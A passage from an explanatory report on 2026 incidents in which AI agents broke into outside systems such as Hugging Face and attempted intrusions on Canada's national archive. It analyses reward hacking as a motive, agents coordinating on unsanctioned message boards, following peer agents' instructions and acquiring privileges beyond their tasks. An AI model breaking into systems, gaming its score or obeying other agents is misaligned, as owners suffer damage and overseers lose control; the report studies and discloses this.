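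OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the text they already had, without accessing Hugging Face.

One of the main organisers on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its task. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had little reason to lose interest. The evidence isn't conclusive, since that agent's transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, also told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

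But the agents also had motives other than their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and many joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. They also tried to acquire tools and privileges that would be useful for many purposes. Anthropic and AISI both describe their agents as working towards their assigned tasks, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

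An agent that takes over outside systems to get a good score is reward hacking, on a larger scale than an agent that circles a lagoon in a boat-racing game to collect points. If it pursues only the score, it may stop once it has a good one, which is partly reassuring. Until then, a difficult task can lead it to take control of systems that have no obvious connection to the task, and their owner suffers the same damage whatever the agent's motive.

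### Attempts and successes

News reports often describe failed attempts and actual intrusions in similar language. The agents at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's review got into private systems. Google also disclosed successful intrusions, according to Collins. AISI's agents failed in their most serious attempts, and Epoch lost no private data.

More failed attempts came to light in the autumn. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive*, reports that the research organisation Transluce traced attempts on Library and Archives Canada in May and June to AI agents. The Canadian government saw no sign of a breach, and OpenAI was reviewing the findings.

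Activity counts can also overstate the number of attacks. The 36,411 requests to Epoch's site came from about 40 agents with one aim. A single success can matter far more than thousands of failures. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery gave hundreds of others a way in.

A failed attempt still shows that the agent had a network route to the target and would use it, and that the target's protections or the agent's lack of skill kept it out. Because training keeps improving skill, an attempt that fails against a site this year may succeed next year if the site doesn't change.

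### What training contributed

Earlier experiments suggest that pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge of websites, commands and common software weaknesses, while reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more reliable. Zhu and colleagues found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from recovering after mistakes. The same persistence that helps an agent finish a library form after a page fails to load could also help it keep trying to enter a system that has denied it access.

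The investigations of the 2026 incidents don't test this explanation. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose during training. The Decoder reports that METR proposed, in a separate post, that future investigations examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced misbehaviour.

OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. If attempts that used the boards earned higher rewards on average, a policy gradient method would have made such attempts more likely, but METR doesn't report whether they earned more. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed instructions from the board so readily. If so, their cooperation was a side effect of deliberate training rather than something they developed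 for themselves.

Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning, in a sealed copy of the same environment, would separate the two contributions. Outside researchers can't do this with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes it as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but withheld some details of its training from METR's published report. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers can't use it either.
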